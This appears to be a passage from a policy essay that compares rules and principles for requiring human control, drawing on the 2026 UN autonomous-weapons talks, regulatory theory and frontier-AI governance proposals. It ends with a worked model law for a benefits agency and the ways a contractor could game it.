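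The draft does contain firm prohibitions on using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects states cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. These prohibitions mostly apply existing law to a new kind of weapon, and they still depend on a judgement about what the army could have foreseen.

### The order of the words

The group held the final session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, shows how important the delegates considered the word order.

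Israel's delegate supported the change. He argued that treating judgement and control as a single human activity encourages people to think that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, whereas a human can exercise judgement earlier, through the design, the planning and the decision to activate it. The British delegate added that armed forces also control their weapons by means other than a person's direct action. Pakistan's delegate objected that if only judgement is called "human", readers might conclude that a machine can control itself.

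States also disagreed about when people must make this judgement. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Norway's delegate feared that a decision before activation would then always be enough, although the law requires commanders to take constant care and to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate said that a commander could satisfy the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if nobody could restrain it afterwards. He distinguished taking care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

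Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, leaving no time to intervene. Norway answered that the proposal did not demand constant control, only that if the law requires a new judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

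Norway's answer deals with most of Singapore's objection. An air defence crew doesn't need to approve each interception, but it can switch the system off when it learns that a passenger plane is approaching. A drone that searches a valley for hours is a harder case for supporters of a looser text, because refugees might arrive after launch. If the crew cannot recall the drone, they must rely on the judgement they made before launching it.

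### Duties or a menu?

The delegates also had to decide whether the listed measures were obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, argued that every autonomous weapon needed all of the measures, though the details would vary. It pointed out that the draft already left those details open by setting no maximum area or time. Bangladesh's delegate worried that phrases such as "inter alia" and "can limit" would make the safeguards optional.

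Israel's delegate considered the measures practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted the introduction to read "can include, where appropriate, the following". He said South Korea, the United States and others shared this understanding. Canada's delegate also said the measures were not cumulative obligations.

The ICRC has the stronger argument on most of the list. The differences between weapons are a good reason not to set the same maximum flying time for an air defence battery and a tank-hunting drone, but a much weaker reason to let an army set no limit at all. Israel had a stronger case on the rule about changing the mission, since lawful software updates might take place within limits that people had already approved.

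The chair's draft introduced the list without making it either mandatory or optional, which Norway's delegate called "quite clever". Pakistan's delegate preferred a mandatory list but would accept this wording, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." The ambiguity meant both sides could sign a sentence they had disagreed on, and each government can apply its own reading to its own weapons.

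### What the last days removed

The group adopted its report by consensus after a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that the United States had sought flexibility in it, including on human judgement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair called the report "a monumental result". He said it included a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to put that requirement into practice, and a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

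Human Rights Watch welcomed the affirmation of human control but said that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening provisions with wide support. It listed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses. An earlier version had required effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible, but the December 2025 draft left this out. The chair put the words back in the July 2026 draft, and the final report dropped them again.

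| Provision | Draft of December 2025 | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General requirement | "Human judgement and control", appropriate to the context | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that control must serve | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the chair's summary |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders give them due regard | Cut, according to Human Rights Watch |
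| Design and development | States must take the requirements into account | References cut, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Targets | Military objects only | Missing from the July draft |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if a weapon cannot comply with IHL | Missing from the chair's redraft of 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Absent | Restored in July, then cut |

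Some of these losses matter less than they appear. Human Rights Watch says the final text covers only IHL, but the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is somewhat wider. Norway's delegate had thought a similar American proposal would include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

The loss of predictability is more serious, because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do has little basis for judging whether to launch it. The deleted words were principles rather than rules, and the older version had softened them with "adequately", so removing them can't have been necessary to accommodate different kinds of weapon. According to the chair, some delegations also objected that the words were not agreed terms of IHL with a shared meaning.

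The chair deleted the paragraph banning the making and transfer of unlawful weapons because delegates couldn't agree on whether it should say "shall" or "should". In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

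The definition of an autonomous weapon shows that the group could still be exact when it wanted to be. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the report's adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. An army therefore can't avoid the definition by describing a weapon as a surveillance drone that happens to be able to attack. The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group chosen by the people planning the attack. If they pick out one column of tanks, that is a specific group. If they tell the drone to attack tanks and let it find them, the drone is choosing within a class and the definition covers it.

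### One text, several readings

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate recorded how her government would understand it. She said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control, and that "must" in the text only reflected duties a state already had. This matters to Turkey because it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. She also read the measure on changing the mission as permitting a weapon to act autonomously within parameters a human had already authorised.

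This last reading is reasonable, because a drone that needed approval for every change of course would hardly be autonomous. The claim that the text sets no new standard is less convincing for the drafts, because Acheson reports that the chair moved the human control requirement from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Still, the report is not binding, so Turkey is right that it creates no legal duty by itself.

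Russia's delegate went further at the September preparatory meeting, saying that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of human control, though he accepted that such control is important for complying with IHL. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Under his approach, the international text would contain little more than the word "control", and each defence ministry would define what that required.

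The American position rests on a legal argument as well as a wish for freedom. The US delegate wanted the text to state existing legal principles accurately and to clearly mark anything that was not existing law, since the parties belong to different treaties. A text that presents a new idea as existing law could lead courts or rival governments to accuse a state of breaking a duty it never accepted.

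Austria's delegate called for legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The statements by Turkey and Russia suggest that interpretations are already diverging. The states that the requirement is meant to bind are also its main interpreters, so they don't need to capture a regulator to influence how it is interpreted.

Shared training could reduce the differences, as it did among Australia's nursing home inspectors. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the last session at which delegates discussed realistic scenarios and how international humanitarian law would apply to them. Attendance was optional, and diplomats who agree on a scenario do not command the units that would use the weapons.

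In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft's specific measures, but it also wanted any future treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It doubted that such weapons could reliably recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers in realistic combat. It wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These stay military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. Both limits would be rules, because they replace a commander's judgement about risk with a category that somebody can check in advance.

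### Two more years

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought a binding agreement by the end of the year.

States got a two-year mandate to work on an instrument whose legal force is still undecided. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference chose "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding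 instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

A comparison with the previous Review Conference supports both of them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days in 2022, if there was enough money. The 2026 mandate gives states two years, an agreed text to start from and a question about legal force that they must answer. However, it is another disappointing mandate after five more years of talks, during which armies have been acquiring these weapons.

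### How much does consensus explain?

Campaigners blame the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes Verity Coyle, the organization's deputy director for crisis, conflict and arms, accusing some states of "weaponizing" consensus against progress. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the 128 voting members (about 55%). In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

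Those votes show that the consensus rule prevented negotiations on a treaty, but not that a majority would have written a more precise one. The record of the talks suggests that a majority would have been more precise on some provisions but not others.

There were probably good reasons to leave out numerical limits. Even the ICRC, which wanted the strictest text, did not ask for a maximum area or flying time. Armies use autonomous weapons against missiles, ships and vehicles, in empty seas and near towns, and nobody has proposed a figure that would suit all these uses. Much of the published evidence on how the weapons perform is also poor. According to a news report, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

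The consensus rule explains the deletions much better. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The states that had wanted those paragraphs accepted the report anyway, because a single refusal would have left the conference without a text. The veto gives an advantage to the states that mind least if the talks fail, such as those content with existing law.

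Consensus can also produce precise texts. In 1995 the CCW parties agreed on a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A year later they agreed that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Most armies gave up little by accepting the laser ban, because they did not depend on such weapons. The mine limits were exact but let armies go on using mines. Consensus seems to favour requirements that the major military powers can easily accept, whether or not they are precise. States have not settled on any technical limits for autonomous weapons, so a general requirement is the easiest to accept.

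### The mine ban as a model

Countries unhappy with the mine restrictions went outside the CCW, and in 1997 they signed a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines completely. Human Rights Watch has proposed the same route for autonomous weapons. The mine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger, as a mine designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Nobody has to decide whether a commander had meaningful control of a mine, and a stockpile is evidence of a breach.

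The ICRC's proposed ban has almost the same wording. It would cover autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that otherwise look for targets resembling people. The ban would set a bright-line rule for the most dangerous cases, and the general requirement of human control could govern the rest.

The line would be over-inclusive, since it would ban a weapon that fired only at armed soldiers in an empty desert. It would also be under-inclusive, because it would allow a drone that attacks vehicles, which can kill a family in a car. Supporters of the line can accept both problems if they think commanders will rarely judge the exceptions correctly in combat.

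Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than mines because a software update can change what they do. The same drone might need a pilot's approval for each attack on Monday and choose its own targets after an update on Tuesday, and an inspector might see no difference. The chair reads the September definition as depending on what the system can do. That would help with a drone that already has the software, but not with one on which the army could install it on the first day of a war.

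A treaty outside the CCW would also probably lack the countries developing the most advanced autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the mine ban. The ban still changed the behaviour of its more than 160 member states, many of which destroyed their stockpiles. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

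A government that wants to leave the mine ban must give formal notice and reasons, then wait at least six months, which gives other governments and the public time to object. Under a requirement of "control and human judgement", a government that felt threatened could let its drones hunt for targets unsupervised for longer and decide that this was now appropriate, and other countries might never find out.

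## How should a regulator choose between the forms, or combine them?

States negotiating over weapons had to find wording that no government would veto. A national regulator has more freedom and can ask which form is likely to work best for the money. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow argues that the answer depends largely on how often people will have to apply the requirement.

Whoever writes a rule has to work out in advance what it should require, which takes research, consultation and drafting, but only once. A principle is quicker to write, but the manager who sets up a review process, the inspector who visits and the tribunal that hears an appeal each have to work out what it requires. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, since the effort of writing a detailed rule is wasted if the situation never arises.

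### How many cases make a rule worthwhile?

Suppose a European regulator wants to require human review of AI recommendations. A rule would cost €900,000 to write and €20 a case to apply. A principle would cost €100,000 to write and €100 a case to apply, because managers and inspectors would need more time and legal advice. The rule would cost €800,000 more to write but save €80 a case, so it would be cheaper overall above 10,000 cases.

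That calculation assumes that both forms lead to equally good decisions. In practice, a rule will require pointless reviews of easy cases and too little work on hard ones. If these problems cost an average of €50 a case, the rule saves only €30 a case and is cheaper only above about 26,700 cases. If they cost €80 or more, the rule is never cheaper. Rewriting the rule when the technology changes raises the threshold further.

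Principles also lead to mistakes. Diver points out in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) that a vague text is easy to misinterpret, so making it more precise may only replace the mistakes of the people who apply it with those of the person who drafted it. In the last row of the table, such misreadings cost €30 a case.

| What the regulator assumes | Rule | Principle | Rule is cheaper above |
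|---|---|---|---|
| Both forms fit equally well | €900,000 + €20 a case | €100,000 + €100 a case | 10,000 cases |
| The rule fits badly | €900,000 + €70 a case | €100,000 + €100 a case | About 26,700 cases |
| The regulator also rewrites the rule once, for €400,000 | €1,300,000 + €70 a case | €100,000 + €100 a case | 40,000 cases |
| Officials also misread the principle | €1,300,000 + €70 a case | €100,000 + €130 a case | 20,000 cases |

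The benefits tool recommends 50,000 refusals a year, so on any of these assumptions a rule would pay for itself within twelve months. But the comparison somewhat overstates the cost of the principle, because inspectors develop rules of thumb and tribunals build up rulings that make later cases cheaper to decide. Suppose that after 5,000 cases the principle costs only €20 a case to apply, like the rule. The principle's total is then €500,000 + €20*n*, and if the two fit equally well, it stays €400,000 below the rule's total however many cases follow.

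That saving does not account for the effects on the first 5,000 cases. Kaplow's second factor is that people can find out what a rule requires more easily than what a principle requires, so they are more likely to comply with a rule. Under the principle, the agency's managers would at first have to guess what "effective" meant, and some claimants would lose money before a tribunal explained it.

Kaplow's comparison also treats the costs as known. But the agency knows much better than the regulator what a careful review costs, and has a reason to exaggerate. Under a principle, it can use the exaggerated figure both when the regulator drafts the text and when an inspector asks why the reviews were so short.

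### A retirement age for pilots

Diver, an American law professor, based his article partly on a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies and has generally favoured precise rules. He concluded that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule. He divided precision into three qualities. A transparent text uses words that everyone concerned understands in the same way, an accessible one is easy to apply to a particular situation, and a congruent one produces the results its author wanted.

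His example is the rule that then barred American airline pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The rule is clear, but it grounds some safe pilots and leaves some dangerous ones in the air. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the rule's purpose better, but people will disagree about who poses one. The regulator could instead publish tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements. These might be objective and accurate, but laborious to use.

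Fixing one fault tends to bring back another. If the regulator exempts unusually fit pilots over sixty, somebody has to define "unusually fit", and handling the requests may cost as much as applying the vague version to everyone. If the regulator adds a list of factors to "unreasonable risk", such as age, alertness and skill, pilots still don't know how much each factor counts. Article 14 of the AI Act has much the same problem, because the abilities it lists apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

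Diver suggests an experiment that regulators could use to test requirements for human control. They would give invented cases to a sample of the people who will apply the text. Agreement among the answers measures transparency, agreement with the drafter's answers measures congruence, and the time taken measures accessibility. Diver calls these measures expensive proxies, but it would not cost much to show 50 inspectors the same 20 review systems and ask which ones count as "effective" oversight. If the inspectors split evenly on most of the systems, the word needs a clearer definition before it becomes law.

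In his framework, clear rules are most valuable against harmful conduct that people can easily hide, in fields with many disputes, and where scattered officials work far from their supervisors. Flexible wording is most valuable where a wrong classification does great damage. Reviewing benefit refusals has all of these features. An official can easily hide that they have not read one of 50,000 files, and a claimant can lose their home because of a wrong refusal. A regulator could therefore prescribe the steps that officials must take but leave the decision on each claim to their judgement.

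Diver expects bodies with many members to prefer vague texts, because the members then have less to agree on. That fits the UN weapons talks well. It also means that a law's vagueness may be better evidence that many people had to approve it than that vagueness suits the problem.

### When more rules bring less certainty

Legislators usually choose rules because they want certainty. John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the nursing home study, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that rules provide it only where the matter is simple and stable and the economic stakes are modest. Where the matter is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests, he thinks principles provide more certainty.

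On this argument, each rule that closes a gap creates new boundaries, and a company with a lot of money at stake can pay lawyers to find a route between them. The regulator responds with more rules, and eventually nobody is sure how they all fit together. An ordinary driver has no comparable reason to hire a lawyer about a speed limit. In Braithwaite's theory, the most certain arrangement for complex matters is a binding principle with non-binding rules beneath it. Companies can use the rules as worked examples, but following them is no defence for a scheme that defeats the principle.

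Comparing two faces at a stadium gate is simple and fairly stable, which supports the AI Act's two-person rule. A laboratory's control over its own models is complex, changes every few months and affects businesses worth billions. The benefits tool is in between, and could become more complex if the agency replaced it with a team of AI agents.

The theory also needs regulators and companies to talk enough to share an understanding of the principle. Australia's nursing home inspectors and the homes had that understanding, but the homes still failed many of the standards. The Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock also understood each other, and their understanding let the bank carry on as it was.

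### Advice about disasters

The three theories lead to different conclusions about rare but catastrophic failures, such as a laboratory losing control of a model. Kaplow's analysis favours a principle on drafting costs alone. If the leading developers released a total of 50 models a year, it would take 200 years to reach the 10,000 cases at which the rule in the first row of the table becomes cheaper.

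But drafting costs hardly matter here. If each release carried a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing €100 billion, the expected loss would be €10 million a release. A regulator should then choose the form that reduces that chance more, but it can't identify that form from Kaplow's arithmetic.

Diver's conditions favour clear rules because losing control of AI would be extremely harmful and a company could hide the warning signs. They also favour flexible rules, because misclassifying a dangerous model as safe would be extremely harmful too. Braithwaite's theory favours principles, but it mainly concerns companies that stand to gain enough money to pay lawyers to exploit a rule, so it is of limited use for harms that nobody could reverse.

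Timing seems to matter more than vagueness in these cases. A court that decides what "safe" required after a disaster is too late to prevent it, and the threat of a later penalty does little to deter a company that could not pay for the damage. This is a strong argument for deciding a requirement's content beforehand, but it doesn't settle how precise the requirement must be. A regulator can apply a vague principle in advance by examining each model before its release. Diver notes that licensing standards are usually less precise than prohibitions, because officials have to predict complicated future conduct. Approval in advance would protect people only if those officials can recognise a dangerous model.

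### Start vague, then tighten

Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators cannot yet do this well, and design their approach to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) around that limit. For each requirement, they ask how detailed it should be at most and whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. Their answers differ from one safety practice to another.

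Reporting duties can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they want about a model and companies may be reluctant to disclose it. Security controls should be moderately specific. National security experts know a lot about protecting secrets, but AI systems have unfamiliar weaknesses. Tests for dangerous capabilities should stay general for now, because developers are still learning how to bring out abilities that a model does not show at first, and the best method may differ from model to model.

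Schuett and colleagues want close supervision while the requirements are still general. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new model, as Britain's offshore operators do. Some officials might work permanently in the developer's offices, and outside evaluators would check the company's main claims. The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise.

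They state seven assumptions behind this plan and say a more rule-heavy approach might be better if people contest any of them. They wrote about developers of frontier systems, so the assumptions may not hold for ordinary uses of AI.

| Assumption | A laboratory controlling its most capable models | An agency reviewing benefit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Holds | Mostly fails, since automation bias is familiar and the tool does one job |
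| Many safety practices are new | Holds | Holds in part, since the methods exist but reviewers still miss many errors |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Holds in part, though outsiders have also found gaps in developers' monitoring | Mostly fails, since researchers and the agency's own officials can test ways of reviewing |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds | Holds for the agency, which saves money on unnoticed errors |
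| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds | Holds in part, since inspectors can learn benefits law and demand the logs |
| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write rules | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for a few very large companies | Fails for small councils and hospitals |

The first two assumptions look as sound for laboratories in late 2026 as they did when Schuett and colleagues wrote them. Britain's AI Security Institute has found no reliable evidence that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, so nobody can write a rule that names an adequate technique.

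The sixth assumption matters most, because close supervision is what makes the initial vagueness safe. Schuett and colleagues argue that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can hire independent experts where they need help. For the review of benefit refusals, specifying may often be easier than assessing. Parliament can write "two people must confirm" in a minute, but an inspector might need weeks to find out whether officials' oversight is effective.

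Weak regulators also fail to enforce precise rules, as New York's department did with hiring audits. But the state's auditors could expose that failure by checking the companies again. If the law had required only "responsible" hiring tools, the department could have called the auditors' different findings a matter of opinion.

The conflict of interest in the fourth assumption does not clearly favour either form, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. A company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. However, the conflict does make the promised move towards rules less certain, because companies that have spent years building their own interpretation into their products will have reasons to resist it.

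### The case for fixed limits now

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the opposing case. ARI writes that over the previous two years each of the three leading American developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. It calls principles necessary but insufficient, and wants binding federal standards that developers can inform but not write. Models would have to pass substantive tests before release, and the government would provide independent checks until a market of private auditors exists.

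ARI's argument is strongest on who decides the limits. If a developer can revise its own limits whenever they become inconvenient, a regulator supervising it under a broad principle has little to hold it to. An early legal limit, even a crude one, means that a company wanting to exceed it must ask permission or break the law. Schuett and colleagues mention possible limits, including a list of prohibited model capabilities and a cap on the computing power used for training.

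Rules would also restrain the government. According to ARI, the Trump administration limited Anthropic's deployment of its Mythos-class models in June 2026, and it also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this effectively a licensing scheme, and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model so that penalties don't depend on "political whims". A 2018 research paper for the UK government also includes limiting the regulator's discretion and keeping it accountable for results among the strengths of rules.

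American nuclear regulation shows the risk of setting detailed rules too early. Schuett and colleagues describe how regulators first set specific requirements for power plants. These requirements failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and people also found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. The nuclear regulators started in a better position than today's AI regulators, because the US military had developed the technology and the government initially knew more about it than the industry did.

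ARI's own conditions use vague terms, requiring developers to have "adequate safeguards" and letting the government restrict models that pose "substantial risks". ARI was preparing a detailed proposal, so it may simply not have set the numbers yet. But the vague terms also suggest that its dispute with Schuett and colleagues is partly about who makes the final decision, since they too want binding principles and regulators who can correct companies.

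For human control, a legislator could side with ARI on whatever is easy to check and would be hard to recover later, such as a working way to shut a system down, logs, and prompt reports when controls fail. It could require these without knowing the best way to supervise a model. A cap on computing power is also easy to check, but it would be a poor measure of control if a small model could do as much harm as a large one.

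### Ways of combining the forms

In *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, Cunningham (2007) calls it a misconception that complex regulatory systems are either rules-based or principles-based. Most contain both, and how they are combined matters a great deal.

A legislator can pair a principle with a safe harbour. The agency would have to control refusals "effectively", but it would not be penalised if it followed a published method. This reduces the uncertainty that makes cautious managers overspend, and still lets bold ones try something better. Some guidance is probably unavoidable. Sethi argues in *Rules, Principles and the Added Value of Best Practice* that principles can suit complex fields such as health research, but that people often need additional guidance.

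A safe harbour creates a risk that every developer will adopt the approved method and keep using it after it has stopped working. ARI says that developers who comply with a federal framework should not gain a safe harbour from state law, or even a presumption against liability. A middle course is to presume that developers who follow the method comply, unless an inspector has evidence that they don't. Harmonised standards work this way in the EU. The principle still applies, but the inspector has to find the evidence.

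A regulator can also put a hard minimum inside a broad duty. The AI Act's two-person check sits inside a general requirement for effective oversight, and the UN draft on weapons listed measures under its general requirement. An inspector can enforce the minimum from the first day, and the broad duty covers what the drafters forgot. But an organisation may still treat the minimum as all it has to do, and a court may doubt that Parliament wanted more, since it did not say so.

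Under comply or explain, an organisation must follow a rule or publish its reasons for departing from it. British listed companies already do this with a code on how their boards should work. The method helps when a rule covers cases it shouldn't, because a benefits office with unusual cases can use another kind of review and explain why. It does nothing about practices that the rule fails to cover, and it works only if somebody reads the explanations and can punish a bad one. People refused benefits can't do this the way shareholders can, by selling their shares.

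A management duty checked by performance tests addresses the main weakness of planning laws, which is that a plan can look excellent on paper and fail in practice. The agency designs its own review system, and the inspector plants wrong refusals to see whether the system catches them. The tests still miss failures that the inspector has not imagined, and a company may learn to recognise when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test.

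Scheduled review makes legislators reconsider figures that technology has made out of date. If a rule lapses when they do nothing, opponents can end it just by causing a delay. If it stays in force, it can survive for decades after becoming obsolete. In both cases, interested parties know the review date and can prepare for it, and a company with a permanent legal department will usually prepare better than a claimants' charity.

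### A combined rule for the benefits agency

A law for the agency could use all five methods:

1. The agency must control its refusals effectively, so that people who are entitled to a benefit receive it.
2. Before a refusal goes out, a named official with authority to reverse it must read the file, record a provisional decision without seeing the tool's recommendation, and give a reason that cites the file. No official may review more than 60 files a day.
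3. The agency must write, follow and update a plan for finding its own mistakes.
4. Twice a year, without warning, an inspector plants 100 wrong refusals in the ordinary queue. Officials must catch at least half of them, and must not reverse more than 5% of correct refusals.
5. The agency may depart from clause 2 for a defined group of claims if it publishes its reasons and passes a separate test on that group.
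6. If the agency meets clauses 2 to 4, the inspector presumes that it meets clause 1. Evidence that many wrong refusals still go out, or that the agency took a step only to satisfy the wording, defeats the presumption.
7. Parliament reviews the figures every two years, and the old ones apply until it replaces them.

This limit requires four reviewers, who would cost about £200,000 a year. The 50% target is low, but it is about the best that reviewers managed in the experiments closest to this task. The test separates good reviewing from bad fairly well. If officials really catch 60% of errors, the agency passes about 98% of the time, and if they catch 40%, it passes about 3%.

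The law is now less accessible, in Diver's sense, because few claimants would read seven clauses. Kaplow suggests that some complexity may be unavoidable, because people devise ways around simple commands. The law also suits only a large agency. A council that refuses 200 claims a year would make about four mistakes at the same error rate, and 100 planted mistakes would far outnumber them.

### How a company would attack it

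Suppose the government pays a company a fixed annual fee to run the agency, so every hour of review reduces the company's profit. Its lawyers would start with the limit of 60 files a day, which doesn't specify the length of a working day. The company could hire people for one-hour shifts and have each person review 60 files at a minute each. The reviews would take about 830 hours a year instead of roughly 6,250. Parliament could limit files per hour instead, but the company would then look for another gap in the rule.

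The provisional decision is even easier to defeat, because the queue contains only files where the tool recommended refusal. An official knows the recommendation without seeing it, and can type "refuse" 60 times in a row. The agency could mix in claims that the tool recommended paying. Adding one for every four refusals would mean 12,500 more files a year and a fifth reviewer, and an official who always typed "refuse" would still match the tool four times out of five.

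A language model could write the reasons. The company could also avoid refusing claims by repeatedly asking a claimant for the same document until the person gave up. Clause 2 would not apply, because nobody had refused the claim. The broad duty in clause 1 covers this, because a person entitled to a benefit did not receive it. But an inspector would have to think to check abandoned claims, and the company's lawyers would argue that the presumption in clause 6 protected the company.

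Under clause 5, the company could split its claims into dozens of small groups, declare each one simple, and point out that none is big enough for a reliable test. The inspector can respond by choosing the groups.

The planted errors make most of these tricks unprofitable, because an official who spends a minute on each file is unlikely to catch half the errors, whatever time the log records. A company that wants to save money therefore gains most by recognising the planted files, perhaps by checking which claimants don't appear in any other database. An inspector can look for this by comparing the test result with ordinary refusals, but the low target makes this harder. About 1% of signed refusals are wrong if officials catch half of all errors, and about 2% are if they catch none outside the test. Reliably telling those rates apart might require rechecking some 2,000 files, which at an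 hour each is more than a year's work for one person.

The company could also comply honestly but do no more than required. Once its officials catch 55% of errors, it passes comfortably and has no financial reason to improve, although 450 people a year still wrongly lose their benefits. At the two-yearly review, it could use its own results as evidence that 55% is about the best people can do.

The easiest way to weaken these checks is to cut the inspector's budget. The company would like fewer tests, and the government that hired it saves money whenever a wrong refusal goes unnoticed. Parliament could write the number of tests into the law, as clause 4 does, but a later government could still provide only two inspectors for a job that needs ten.
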